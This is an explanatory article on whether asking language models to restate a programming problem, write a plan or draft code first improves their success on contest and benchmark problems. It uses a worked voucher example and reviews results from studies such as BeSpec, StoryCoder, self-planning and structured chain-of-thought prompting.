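# Asking Language Models to Restate, Plan or Draft Before Writing Code

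## Hard programming tasks and prompts that ask for text before code

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can write programs from descriptions in ordinary language. A user can ask a model for the program at once, which researchers call direct generation, or ask for some other text first. That text may be a restatement, which rewords the problem without changing its meaning, constraints or correct answers; a plan, which describes the method of solution in ordinary language; or a draft program, which the model can read while it writes the final version.

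Asking a model to explain its solution before writing code can raise or lower its score substantially. In *Idea First, Code Later*, Hadhoud, Elsetohy and colleagues (2026) gave 19 models 83 problems from university programming contests. Each model tried the problems once by writing code directly and once after writing its own explanation of the solution. DeepSeek-R1 rose from 24 problems solved (28.9%) to 38 (45.8%), while GPT-OSS-120B fell from 34 (41.0%) to 26 (31.3%). Both are reasoning models, so they wrote the explanation in addition to the long working they are trained to produce before answering. GPT-OSS-120B therefore outscored DeepSeek-R1 when asked for code directly but trailed it when asked for an explanation first.

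If a model fails a problem when the prompt asks for code immediately but solves it when the prompt asks for a plan first, which result measures its ability?

### A contest problem and its judge

The hard problems in this research mostly come from programming contests, which have a settled format. A problem consists of a statement, often wrapped in a little story, then limits on running time and memory, a description of the input and output, and one or more worked samples. A small invented example looks like this:

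> Gift voucher
>
> A shop sells n items. A customer has a voucher for t coins and must spend exactly that amount on two different items. In how many ways can the customer choose them?
>
> Time limit: 2 seconds. Memory limit: 256 MB.
>
> Input: the first line holds n and t (2 ≤ n ≤ 200,000; 1 ≤ t ≤ 2 × 10^9). The second line holds the n prices, whole numbers between 1 and 10^9.
>
> Output: one number, the count of ways.
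>
> Sample input: 5 6 on the first line, 1 5 3 3 5 on the second.
>
> Sample output: 3

In the sample, the 1-coin item goes with either of the 5-coin items, and the two 3-coin items go together. The limits come from a real problem on the contest site Codeforces, which Li, Choi and colleagues (2022) print in full in *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*. They divide solving such a problem into understanding the statement, finding an algorithm that is fast enough, and implementing it without mistakes.

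Contestants send their programs to a server, the judge, which runs each one on hidden tests and returns a verdict. "Compile error" means that the code is not a valid program, "wrong answer" that the output was incorrect on some test, and "runtime error" that the program crashed. "Time limit exceeded" and "memory limit exceeded" mean that the program used more time or memory than allowed. A program is accepted only if it passes every test.

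Hidden tests matter because an incorrect program can pass the samples. For example, a program that always prints 3 passes the sample above. Researchers who reuse contest problems do not always have good tests either. Li and colleagues estimated that 30% to 60% of the programs that passed the tests in earlier datasets were incorrect. They generated additional tests for their own dataset, which reduced the figure to 4%.

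### The same problem restated, planned and drafted

A restatement of the voucher problem might read, "Given a list of up to 200,000 whole numbers and a total t, count the pairs of positions whose numbers add up to t, treating equal numbers at different positions as different." This leaves out the shop but keeps the size limit, because without it any correct method would do, however slow, and the problem would be different and much easier. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Task, Different Statement*, accept a rewrite as legal only if it keeps the meaning, the constraints, the goal and the form of the answer, and gives away no part of the solution.

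The obvious plan is to check every pair and count those that add up to t. This plan is correct for every list, but it needs 200,000 × 199,999 / 2 checks, or about 2 × 10^10. A computer that makes a billion checks a second would need 20 seconds, and the limit is 2. The program would pass the sample but fail the large hidden tests with "time limit exceeded".

A good plan is to go through the list once, using a hash table to count how often each number has appeared so far. Looking up an entry in a hash table takes about the same time however many entries it has. For each number x, the program looks up how many earlier numbers equal t − x, adds that count to the answer, and only then records x. On the sample list 1, 5, 3, 3, 5 with total 6, the five look-ups give 0, 1, 0, 1 and 1, so the answer is 3. The whole job takes 200,000 steps.

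A draft program in Python could be:

```python
n, t = map(int, input().split())
prices = list(map(int, input().split()))
seen = {}
answer = 0
for x in prices:
    seen[x] = seen.get(x, 0) + 1
    answer += seen.get(t - x, 0)
print(answer)
```

This draft follows the good plan but records x before the look-up, so each 3-coin item forms a pair with itself and the program prints 5 for the sample instead of 3. A model that can see the draft while it writes its final answer may fix the program by swapping the two lines inside the loop, or it may copy the mistake.

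A program that gets the order right can still fail. If all 200,000 items cost the same and t is twice that price, the answer is about 2 × 10^10, and a C++ program that keeps its count in an ordinary 32-bit integer will overflow at about 2.1 billion. The judge would return "wrong answer" even though the plan was sound.

### Why earlier text changes the program

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, given the prompt and the text so far, and the software picks one and adds it to the text. The model cannot go back and delete. A program that opens with two nested loops over a list has more or less settled on checking every pair, and each later token has to fit that beginning. If the model plans first, it can write "this takes 2 × 10^10 checks, which is too slow" before it has written any code.

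In symbols, let x be the problem, p a plan, c the code, and M(a | b) the probability that the model writes a after reading b. Direct generation draws the code straight from the problem:

c ~ M(c | x)

The two-stage scheme draws a plan first and then draws the code from the problem and the plan together:

p ~ M(p | x), then c ~ M(c | x, p)

Both stages can happen in one reply, or a tester can make two requests. With two requests, a different model or a person can write the plan, because the second stage needs only the text. Hadhoud and colleagues use two requests. The model writes its explanation once, and that text stays fixed while the model writes the code.

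The scheme makes it easy to see how a plan can hurt. The chance of success is the average, over all the plans the model might write, of the chance that code written from that plan will pass:

P(pass) = Σ M(p | x) × P(pass | x, p), summed over plans p

Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a model plans to use a hash table for the voucher problem 60% of the time and to check every pair the other 40%. It writes a passing program from the hash-table plan 90% of the time and never from the other plan, so it solves the problem 54% of the time when it plans first. Asking for a plan helps if direct generation succeeds 40% of the time, but if direct generation succeeds 70% of the time, perhaps because the model has seen many similar programs, the same plans lower its success rate. The same arithmetic applies when the model writes a restatement or a draft instead of a plan.

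### One attempt or many

A language model picks tokens partly at random, so the same prompt can give a correct program on one attempt and a wrong one on the next. Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct, so pass@1 is the share solved in a single attempt.

The direct way to measure pass@k is to generate k programs per problem and see whether any passes, but the result jumps about from run to run. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, instead generate a larger number n for each problem (they used 200), count the number c that pass, and compute

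pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

averaged over the problems. C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k programs out of n, so the fraction is the share of those choices that contain only failures. In an example from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), 50 of 200 programs pass. Pass@1 is then 0.25. For pass@10 the formula gives 0.948, a little more than the 0.944 that comes from the tempting shortcut 1 − (1 − 0.25)^10, which Chen and colleagues show to be biased.

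The number of attempts can matter more than anything in the prompt. Codex, the early OpenAI model that Chen and colleagues tested, solved 28.8% of their problems with one attempt each and 70.2% with a hundred. To benefit from the extra attempts, a user needs some way to tell which of the hundred programs works. A version of Codex with further training solved 77.5% when the hidden tests were used to choose the program, and 44.5% when the program chosen was the one to which the model gave the highest average probability per token. Li and colleagues therefore treat pass@k as an upper bound, and for their main results allow ten submissions per problem, about what a human contestant might use.

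### Elicitation, and why a score is a lower bound

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from NAAIMES, a network of AI institutes in nine countries and the European Union, defines elicitation as unlocking or enhancing a model's abilities after training in order to measure them at the level relevant to the test. Prompting takes the fewest resources. The British AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists prompts that encourage a model to break a task into parts, along with more involved techniques such as giving it tools or having several copies criticise one another. It cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as five to twenty times more training compute would have.

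A model that passes thorough tests on a problem it has not met before can evidently solve that problem, but a failure shows only that this prompt, with this many attempts, did not produce a solution. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) gives an example from computer security. In one benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo could exploit only 5% of the buffer overflows, a common kind of memory bug. Another team then gave the same model better supporting software, and it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them when allowed several.

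A test score is therefore a lower bound on a model's ability, and the higher of the two scores is the closer estimate. For DeepSeek-R1 that is the 45.8% it reached by explaining first. For GPT-OSS-120B it is the 41.0% from direct generation, and asking for an explanation was bad elicitation. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, go further and argue that a claim about a capability is only a claim about a testing configuration unless it includes the conditions of elicitation. In their audit of academic papers that test language models, only 21.2% of the full texts on reasoning models disclosed whether reasoning was switched on.

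Taking the higher score can mislead. With 83 problems and one attempt at each, some of the gap between two prompts will be luck, and a tester who tries twenty prompts and reports the best score will report one inflated a good deal by luck. NAAIMES therefore wants evaluators to choose their prompts on one set of problems and report results on another. There is also no obvious place to stop, since Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) concedes that some further way of improving the score will always exist. For someone who wants to predict how a model will serve users who just ask for code, the direct score is the relevant one, even where it understates what the model can do.

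### Easy and hard test sets

How much a plan can help depends on the problems. HumanEval, which Chen and colleagues released, is easy. It consists of 164 short Python functions, each to be completed from a brief description. MBPP (Mostly Basic Programming Problems) is also easy. Austin, Odena and colleagues (2021) introduced it in *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models*. Its 974 tasks are suited to entry-level programmers and are usually one sentence long, and the prompt includes three tests for each. APPS has 10,000 problems that range from introductory exercises to competition level.

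LiveCodeBench collects problems from contest sites by date, so that testers can use only those published after a model's training, and it mixes easy problems with hard ones. CodeContests, from Li and colleagues, is hard because it is built on Codeforces problems. The USACO set is also hard, with 307 problems from the USA Computing Olympiad and 10 to 17 hidden tests for each. *Can Language Models Solve Olympiad Programming?* (Shi, Tang and colleagues, 2024) measured a pass@1 of 8.7% for GPT-4 on this set. The 83 contest problems of Hadhoud and colleagues are hard too. Direct generation solved 23.2% of them on average across 19 models, ranging from 3.6% for the weakest model to 67.5% for GPT-5.

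Much of the evidence on restating and planning comes from easy problem sets. Zhang and colleagues, writing in November 2026, took all their code problems from HumanEval and MBPP, although Shi and colleagues had noted solve rates above 90% on those sets two years earlier. The tests in easy sets also tend to miss mistakes that a plan could prevent. If the voucher problem were tested only on three short lists, as in MBPP, a program that checks every pair would pass. Austin and colleagues also suspected that contest problems are worded in a way that hides the algorithm, while MBPP tasks describe more or less literally what the program should do.

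## Restating the problem before solving it

Before choosing an algorithm, someone solving a contest problem has to separate the task from the story around it. Many people do this by restating the problem in their own words. A prompt can ask a language model to do the same, or it can include a restatement written by another model or a person. This could fix failures that happen only because the model misread the original statement.

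### Repeating the statement word for word

The simplest way to restate a problem is to repeat it word for word. For the voucher problem, the prompt would contain the full statement, a line such as "Read the question again:", and the full statement again. An exact copy cannot change the task, and the model does not have to write anything extra.

A second copy of the problem can help because a language model processing a token can use only that token and the ones before it. In the voucher problem, the model reaches the question "In how many ways can the customer choose them?" before it reads that there may be 200,000 items, so it can't take that limit into account at that point. When it reaches the question again in the second copy, it can use the limit from the first.

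Xu, Tao and colleagues (2023), in *Re-Reading Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested repeating the question in the prompt on 14 sets of arithmetic, common-sense and symbol-manipulation questions. With text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model of the time, including the question twice raised arithmetic scores by an average of 3.8 points when the model answered directly and 2.2 points when it reasoned step by step. Scores fell when the prompt held more than two or three copies.

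In *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025) told seven newer models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek not to reason, and compared giving them one copy of the prompt with giving them two. Across 70 combinations of model and test, two copies did significantly better in 47 and significantly worse in none. On a test they created, in which the model reads a list of 50 names and gives the 25th, the second copy raised Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite's accuracy from 21.3% to 97.3%. Padding the prompt with full stops to the same length did not help, so the gain came from repeating the text rather than from the extra length.

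The gain from repeating the prompt nearly disappears when the model reasons first. When Leviathan and colleagues asked for step-by-step thinking, repeating the prompt improved results in 5 comparisons, worsened them in 1 and made no significant difference in 22. They point out that a model's reasoning often begins by repeating parts of the question anyway. *Echoes as Anchors* (Hao, Li and colleagues, 2026) also reports that many reasoning models start by restating the question unprompted. The effect may also depend on how much of the prompt is repeated. *Asking Again and Again* (2024) found that repeating the question alone neither raised nor lowered scores on three question-answering datasets.

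None of these experiments included programming problems. A tester would normally let the model reason about hard ones, in which case a second copy probably adds little.

### Paraphrasing freely

A paraphrase of the voucher problem might read, "A customer has a voucher worth t coins and must use all of it on exactly two of the n items in a shop. Count the pairs of items whose prices add up to t. Items with the same price still count as different items." The last sentence is the useful one because it states a point that the original shows only in the sample, where the two 3-coin items form a pair. A paraphrase can also get this point wrong. If the model writes "two items with different prices", a program that follows the paraphrase will print 2 for the sample instead of 3.

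In *Rephrase and Respond*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 to rephrase and expand each question and then answer it in the same reply. Their motivating example was a question about whether Mother Teresa was born in an even month, which GPT-4 sometimes misread as a month with an even number of days. Across ten tasks of short questions, average accuracy rose from 65.0% to 89.8%, and four other wordings of the instruction gave between 87.2% and 89.0%.

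The gains were very uneven. GPT-4 went from 21.4% to 86.8% at joining the last letters of four names, but only from 84.1% to 85.5% on common-sense questions. Anyone is unlikely to misunderstand the instruction to join four letters, so a good part of the improvement on such a task may come just from the extra text a model writes before it answers when it rephrases in the same reply.

Deng and colleagues also split the method into two requests, so that one model could rephrase a question for another to answer. Vicuna-13B, a much weaker model than GPT-4, did a little better with GPT-4's rephrasings than with its own on five of the six tasks compared. On common-sense questions, for example, it scored 55.0% instead of 51.4%. When a stronger model does the rephrasing, the score therefore reflects both models' abilities.

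For programming, free paraphrase has done little to improve results. Ji, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking and Explaining Large Language Model-Based Code Generation*, ran a small pilot in which ChatGPT rephrased programming problems to be shorter, longer or more formal. The pass rate changed by −0.3, +1.0 and +0.6 points. Jang, Han and Yoo (2026), in *StoryCoder*, tested paraphrases on 265 Codeforces problems rated 2000 or higher. Average pass@10 across eight open-weight models was 18.0% with the original statements and 19.3% with paraphrases, while Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 60.0% to 50.5%.

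### Rewriting to a scheme, and what a rewrite must keep

Zhang and colleagues, whose study asks when restating helps and when it hurts, replace free paraphrase with three prescribed kinds of rewrite.

Decomposition adds a list of subgoals, but not the steps for achieving them. For the voucher problem, the list could be: "Decide when two items form a valid purchase. Count each purchase once, and count equal prices at different positions separately. Report the total within the time limit for 200,000 items."

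Typed Reformulation recasts the task as another kind of task, such as planning, optimisation or verification. The voucher problem calls for a calculation, but rewritten as verification it might read, "For each pair of items, check whether the two prices add up to t, and report how many pairs pass." The correct answer is the same, but the new wording suggests checking every pair, which is too slow, so a rewrite can preserve the task and still make it harder for the model.

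Concept Reduction removes surface detail at three levels. The lightest level removes the shop and keeps the facts in ordinary sentences. The next names the quantities and the relations between them. The most abstract is close to a formula: "Given a_1, …, a_n and t, with n up to 200,000, print the number of pairs i < j for which a_i + a_j = t." Real contest statements contain plenty of surface detail. For example, one problem on the Japanese contest site AtCoder begins, "In some other world, today is the day before Christmas Eve", which *A Study on the Impact of Natural Language Differences in Prompts* (2026) cites as unrelated to the task.

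All three kinds must meet Zhang and colleagues' legality conditions, which rule out any change to the problem's meaning, its constraints or the form of the answer. The rewriter sees only the problem statement, not the answer or the tests, and may not add an intermediate result that can be obtained only by solving the problem. It may suggest another way to reach the answer. By this standard, "for each price x, count the earlier prices equal to t − x" is not a restatement of the voucher problem, because it gives the algorithm.

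Zhang and colleagues checked the rewrites in stages. Fixed rules caught missing numbers and changed units, GPT-4o compared each rewrite with its original, and people inspected a sample. Two annotators independently judged 240 rewrites and agreed on 95.0% of them. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.72 overall but only 0.34 for Concept Reduction, partly because illegal rewrites were rare there. A simpler safeguard is to tell the rewriter which parts of a statement to leave unchanged. *Chain-of-Code Collapse* (2025) includes a prompt for turning programming problems into stories that protects the input, output, examples and constraints in this way.

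### How much legal rewrites help

Zhang and colleagues drew 1,064 problems from eight existing sets, of which three were mathematics, two were logic and three were code (HumanEval and two versions of MBPP). They sorted the problems into nine types, such as searching, explaining and designing, and oversampled the rare types. All eight solver models, which ranged from Llama-3.1-8B to DeepSeek-V4-Pro, received the same rewrites. Each model attempted each version of a problem once, always with the same request to think step by step, so only the problem statement varied.

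On average, the models solved 56.0% of the problems with the original statements and 83.6% with oracle selection, which counts a problem as solved if the model solved any version of it, including the original. Picking the version this way requires the answer key. Oracle selection would produce a large gain even if the rewrites were no better than the original. If a model had an even chance of solving each of six versions of a problem, independently of the others, it would solve at least one of them 98% of the time.

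The averages for two of the families, 68.6% for Concept Reduction and 63.4% for Typed Reformulation, have a milder form of the same flaw because they take the best of several rewrites for each problem. Decomposition has only one rewrite per problem, so its average of 60.5% is what a user would get by decomposing everything. The original statements averaged 4.5 points lower. Most of the gain comes from GPT-4o-mini, which rose from 43.7% to 63.0%. The other seven models gained about 2.4 points on average, though one of them, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, lost 2.7.

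The small average gain is the net result of larger gains and losses. If a problem counts as solved when the model solved either version, the average is 68.2%. Models therefore solved 12.2% of all problems only after decomposition (68.2 − 56.0) and 7.7% only in their original form (68.2 − 60.5).

To find out how much of the oracle's gain was luck, Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini comparable numbers of chances in other ways.

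| What counts as a solved problem | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|
| The original statement, one attempt | 43.7% |
| The original statement, any of three attempts | 50.3% |
| The original statement, any of six attempts | 54.8% |
| The original or any of five free paraphrases | 60.3% |
| The original or any rewrite in a fixed set from the three families | 76.0% |
| Oracle selection, with more recast versions to choose from | 80.7% |

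Extra attempts account for 11 points of the rise, and varying the wording freely adds about 5 more. The remaining gap between 60.3% and 76.0% is good evidence that the structured rewrites affect the model in ways that luck and loose rewording do not. But I would not use the gap to measure how much they improve the model, because some of the logic problems have very few possible answers. If the only options are "valid" and "invalid", a set of rewrites that makes the model switch between them will eventually produce the right one. GPT-4o-mini also gained the most from Decomposition, so the controls might give different results for the other models.

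Which rewrite helps depends on the type of problem. Decomposition raised scores by 16.7 points on classification problems, where the solver chooses among options, but Typed Reformulation lowered scores on them by 23.6 points, even with the best of its rewrites. Concept Reduction raised scores by 33.7 points on problems that ask for an explanation.

A useful method has to choose the rewrite without seeing the answer. Zhang and colleagues tested this on another 1,064 problems by having GPT-4o decide whether and how to rewrite each one. Accuracy was 61.7% with the original statements and 63.8% when GPT-4o had a summary of which family of rewrites had worked for which type of problem. It was 60.0% when GPT-4o relied on its own judgement and 61.4% with random rewriting.

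The informed chooser rewrote only 18.7% of the problems and gained 11.0 points on them, which accounts for its overall gain of 2.1 points. The uninformed chooser rewrote about as many and lost 5.6 points on them. Among problems that the models had solved in their original form, the uninformed chooser turned 13.0% into failures, compared with 1.3% for the informed chooser. Llama-3.1-8B gained the most from informed rewriting, 5.9 points, while GPT-5-mini gained 0.1.

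On the code problems, the gain was close to zero. Zhang and colleagues explain that many of these statements are already short and explicit, so the chooser tended to keep the original wording. That explanation is plausible for HumanEval and MBPP, but the results don't show how rewriting affects a long contest statement with a story and tight limits.

### Restating contest problems

*BeSpec* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of restating the problem. The model first turns the problem statement into a structured specification, which gives the exact input and output format and then a numbered list of requirements, one per line. For the voucher problem, the list might include "a purchase consists of two different positions in the list" and "the output is the number of purchases whose prices add up to t". The list must agree with the samples and may not describe an algorithm.

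In one experiment, Qwen3-Coder-30B skipped the method's remaining steps and wrote its program from the specification. The table shows the percentage of problems it solved this way, and when it wrote code directly, planned first, or used the complete method.

| Problem set | Code directly | Specification, then code | Plan, then code | Complete BeSpec |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests (165 problems) | 5.5 | 15.2 | 17.0 | 33.9 |
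| xCodeEval (300) | 28.0 | 36.3 | 29.7 | 46.3 |
| APPS (300) | 35.0 | 46.3 | 43.7 | 68.0 |
| LiveCodeBench (112) | 27.7 | 33.9 | 35.7 | 45.5 |

Restating the problem first beat direct generation on all four sets, by 6 to 11 points. It did about as well as planning, which makes it hard to say why it worked. The restatement may have corrected misreadings, or writing anything about the problem before the code may have helped. Xu, Wang and colleagues ran this experiment on only one model.

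In the complete method, the model also predicts properties that a correct program must have, for example that the voucher answer stays the same when the prices are reordered. It writes up to 20 different programs, and the system runs them all on test inputs to find any that violate a predicted property. A violation may mean that the program has a bug or that the specification is unclear or wrong. If the specification is the problem, the model repairs it and writes new programs, for up to three rounds.

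Two earlier methods also work on the specification. Specine, introduced in *Aligning Requirement for Large Language Model's Code Generation* (Tian and Chen, 2025), infers from the generated code how the model understood the task and aligns that understanding with the task statement. SpecFix generates many programs, finds inputs on which they disagree, and rewords the statement to remove the ambiguity. Averaged over the six test sets that Xu, Wang and colleagues used, GPT-5-mini scored 50.7% with direct generation, 61.8% with SpecFix, 63.4% with Specine and 70.6% with BeSpec.

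These are large gains, but clarification is only one part of these methods. All three also run programs and try again, and BeSpec used about 105,000 tokens per problem with GPT-5-mini, against 3,400 for direct generation. PairCoder, which leaves the problem statement unchanged and has one copy of the model guide another that writes the code, reached 64.6%, slightly more than Specine. On a sample of 40 problems per model, Xu, Wang and colleagues also tried generating 20 programs and choosing one by majority vote, without repairing the specification. For GPT-5-mini, this scored only 4.7% lower than BeSpec in relative terms, so most of the gain for that model came from having many programs to choose from. For Qwen3-Coder-30B, the vote scored 24.6% lower, so the rest of BeSpec was worth the extra computation for that model.

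Jang and colleagues do the opposite of Concept Reduction and add a story to the problem. The rewriting model picks one of eight algorithm categories and a literary genre, often a fantasy quest, then retells the problem as a narrative with an overview, constraints and examples. Stories written by Gemini 2.5 Flash raised the eight open-weight models' average pass@10 on the Codeforces problems from 18.0% to 27.4%. Because choosing an algorithm category is already a step towards a plan, they also tried stories without the category or the genre. These reached 26.9%, so the category cannot explain much of the improvement.

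The number of attempts explains more of the stories' advantage. The ten attempts with stories used five different stories, each with and without the original statement, while the ten baseline attempts all used the same prompt. The code was generated at a low temperature, which makes attempts at the same prompt similar, so ten attempts at one prompt vary less than ten attempts at ten prompts. The paper's curves fit this explanation, because the stories gave no advantage when a model had only about one to four attempts. Stories seem to make a model's attempts more varied, which does little for someone who asks only once.

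Newer models also gain less. On 175 LiveCodeBench problems, with five attempts each, adding a story to the statement raised Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 65.1% to 66.9%, GPT-5.4-mini from 51.4% to 53.7%, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite from 61.1% to 61.7%, a difference of one problem.

### Do models fail because they misread?

Clarifying a problem statement can turn a wrong program into a correct one. Ji and colleagues show a case where a prompt for the first letter of each word in a string produced a program that capitalised those letters; a more explicit wording produced the right program. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini was given a task to add a tuple to a list, but it changed the list in place and failed the test. When the rewritten prompt included a question about what the list should look like afterwards, the model returned a new list and passed. Tian and Chen follow one problem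 through repeated clarification. The program passed none of the hidden tests at first, 77.6% of them after one correction to the specification, and all of them by the sixth round.

Contest problems can be ambiguous in the same way. In an example that Xu, Wang and colleagues adapted from CodeContests, the player may erase the number at position i if it is not divisible by i + 1, and the question is whether the player can erase the whole sequence. In the sequence 1, 3, the player can erase the 1 because it is not divisible by 2. If the 3 then moves up to position 1, the player can erase it too, because it is not divisible by 2. If it stays at position 2, the player cannot erase it, because it is divisible by 3. The short statement leaves unclear whether the remaining numbers move up, so a model that guesses wrong can write a program that correctly solves a different problem.

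Misreadings seem to cause only a minority of failures on hard problems. Xu, Wang and colleagues used GPT-5-mini, which agreed with a human on 80% of a sample of 100, to sort the failures that remained after each method had finished. The specification was at fault in 37 of 1,063 failures for BeSpec, 96 of 1,336 for SpecFix and 143 of 1,252 for Specine. Most of the other programs followed a sound specification and failed mainly because they used a wrong algorithm, crashed or ran too long. These counts leave out misreadings that the methods had already repaired, so they understate how often models misread at first. They do show that most hard problems stay unsolved even after the model reads them correctly. Experts who examined 22 editorials also found misunderstanding rare.

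Rewriting a problem can also cause the model to misread it. Xu, Wang and colleagues compared specifications before and after repair in 120 runs. The repairs improved the specification in 55 runs and introduced an error in 12. In 11 of those 12, the model had added a false rule or removed a correct one while diagnosing the fault or rewriting the text. Zhang and colleagues describe a similar failure. GPT-4o-mini correctly answered a question about how a typical person would judge the cause of an event at work, but got it wrong after a rewrite turned it into a policy evaluation with extra detail.

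Giving the solver the original statement along with the rewrite has mixed results. On the Codeforces problems, with five attempts each, Claude 3.5 Haiku solved 44.6% from the original statement, 32.5% from its own stories alone, and 48.7% from the stories and the original together. GPT-4.1-mini did better with the stories alone, solving 42.3%, compared with 35.5% when given both.

The samples are a more dependable check. In 10 of the 120 runs that Xu, Wang and colleagues examined, all the candidate programs shared the same misreading, so comparing them did not reveal it. In all 10, a sample from the statement exposed the error. In the voucher problem, a program that requires two different prices prints 2 where the sample output is 3, so running it once on the sample reveals the mistake.

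## Writing a plan and then the program

After a model understands a problem, it still has to choose an algorithm, and writing a plan could help it choose well. Planning prompts raised scores substantially in the first experiments, in 2023, but on models from 2025 and 2026 they lower scores more often than they raise them.

### Self-planning

*Self-planning Code Generation with Large Language Models* (Jiang, Dong and colleagues, 2023) describes the method that later studies copy. The method uses two requests to the same model, one for the plan and one for the program. The first prompt contains worked examples, eight by default, each with a programming problem and a human-written plan. The new problem comes last, and the model continues the pattern by writing a plan for it.

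The handwritten plans are numbered lists. Each step is one small job, phrased as a command, and it stays general. "Check if a number is prime" is a good step, but a list of the divisors to try is too detailed. Steps can include conditions and loops. For the voucher problem, a plan in this style might be:

1. Read n, t and the list of prices.
2. Create an empty table of counts.
3. Loop through the prices and add to the answer the number of earlier prices equal to t minus the current price.
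4. Record the current price in the table.
5. Print the answer.

One HumanEval problem is to find the n-th number that is both prime and a Fibonacci number. When code-davinci-002, a later version of Codex, was asked for code directly, it copied the five sample answers from the prompt and then computed Fibonacci numbers without checking whether they were prime. When it planned first, it wrote four steps that treated the two conditions separately, and its program had a function for each.

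The main experiment used HumanEval, excluding the eight problems in the prompt, and the 427 hand-checked problems in the sanitized version of MBPP. Jiang and colleagues also scored the programs on versions of both sets with more than 100 extra tests per problem. The table shows pass@1 percentages for code-davinci-002.

| Test set | Direct, no examples | Examples of problems with code | Chain-of-thought | Self-written plan | Plan from the reference code |
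|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 48.1 | 52.6 | 53.9 | 60.3 | 74.4 |
| HumanEval, extra tests | 37.2 | 44.2 | 45.5 | 46.2 | 57.7 |
| MBPP | 49.8 | 53.5 | 54.5 | 55.7 | 65.1 |
| MBPP, extra tests | 37.7 | 38.2 | 39.6 | 41.9 | 50.7 |

In the chain-of-thought column, the examples contained detailed comments on a correct program, and the model wrote similar comments before its code. Jiang and colleagues think this helped less because such detailed comments are about as hard to write as the program. For the last column, the model turned the reference solution into a plan, so those scores estimate how much good plans would help.

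The headline gain, from 48.1% to 60.3%, compares a prompt with no examples to one with eight worked examples. Examples without plans already reach 52.6%, so the plans added 7.7 points, or about 12 problems. With the stricter extra tests, self-written plans were only 2.0 points ahead of plain examples on HumanEval and 3.7 points ahead on MBPP. Many of the additional programs that passed the original tests with planning seem to have been wrong.

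Planning helped most on the harder problems. GPT-4 rated the difficulty of each HumanEval problem from 0 to 10, and people reviewed the ratings.

| Difficulty rating | Problems | Direct | Chain-of-thought | Self-written plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 67 | 65.2 | 68.1 | 71.2 |
| 3 | 47 | 36.2 | 44.7 | 55.3 |
| 4 or more | 43 | 31.1 | 37.3 | 50.2 |

The gain was 6 points on the easiest group and 19 on each of the others. But the hardest group starts at a rating of 4 out of 10 and consists of short functions, so the result is little evidence about contest problems. The direct scores here also come from the prompt without examples, which makes the gain from planning look larger in every row.

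Weak models did not benefit from planning first. With four examples in the prompt, code-cushman-001, a model with 13 billion parameters, fell from 34.0% to 30.1% when it wrote its own plans, but rose to 44.9% when code-davinci-002 wrote them. Three smaller models solved almost nothing with or without a plan. Among three models with 175 billion parameters, text-davinci-002 gained 1.9 points, text-davinci-003 gained 10.3 and code-davinci-002 gained 10.9, so size was only part of the explanation. Training on human feedback or code may have made the last two better planners.

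### Structured chain-of-thought

The voucher plan above doesn't show whether step 4 belongs inside the loop in step 3. If the model puts step 4 after the loop, the table stays empty while the loop runs and the program prints 0.

Li, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Structured Chain-of-Thought Prompting for Code Generation*, remove this kind of ambiguity by having the model write its plan with the three structures from which any program can be built: sequence (one step after another), branch (if and else) and loop. The plan opens with the names and types of the input and output. A structured plan for the voucher problem could look like this:

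```
Input: n, t: whole numbers; prices: list of whole numbers
Output: answer: whole number
1: set answer to 0 and create an empty table of counts
2: for each price x in prices do
3:     if the table has a count for t - x then
4:         add that count to answer
5:     add 1 to the count for x
6: print answer
```

The indentation shows that line 5 belongs to the loop and comes after the look-up. The steps are written in ordinary language. Li, Li and colleagues inspected 100 structured plans and found that 74 were more abstract than pseudocode. For example, a step might be to calculate the sum of a list, where pseudocode would spell out the loop.

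As in self-planning, the method uses two requests, each with three worked examples. The second request also warns the model that the plan may contain errors and tells it to check the plan before writing the code. The table shows pass@1 in percent. ChatGPT is gpt-3.5-turbo-0301, Codex is code-davinci-002, and MBCPP is a C++ counterpart of MBPP.

| Model and test set | Direct, no examples | Examples of problems with code | Chain-of-thought | Structured chain-of-thought |
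|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, HumanEval | 49.7 | 52.5 | 53.3 | 60.6 |
| ChatGPT, MBPP | 37.1 | 40.0 | 41.8 | 47.0 |
| ChatGPT, MBCPP | 47.5 | 52.6 | 53.5 | 57.1 |
| Codex, HumanEval | 40.2 | 42.9 | 43.8 | 49.8 |
| Codex, MBPP | 27.1 | 33.2 | 35.7 | 38.3 |
| Codex, MBCPP | 40.3 | 44.1 | 45.8 | 48.3 |

Structured plans scored highest in every row, 2.6 to 7.4 points above ordinary chain-of-thought. The comparison isn't quite even, though, because the other prompts generated code with a good deal of randomness, at a temperature of 0.8. With structured plans, only the plan was generated that way. The code was then written by always taking the most probable token, which tends to produce fewer mistakes.

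Li, Li and colleagues also removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered. On HumanEval, ChatGPT scored 60.6% with the complete method, 59.7% when its plans left out only the input and output lines, and 55.7% when they left out only the branches and loops. It scored 55.2% with full pseudocode. If these variants used the same sampling as the complete method, the gain in a fair comparison is about 5 points rather than 7.4, and most of it comes from marking where loops and branches begin and end. The choice of examples mattered little, as three different sets of example problems gave scores between 59.4% and 60.6%.

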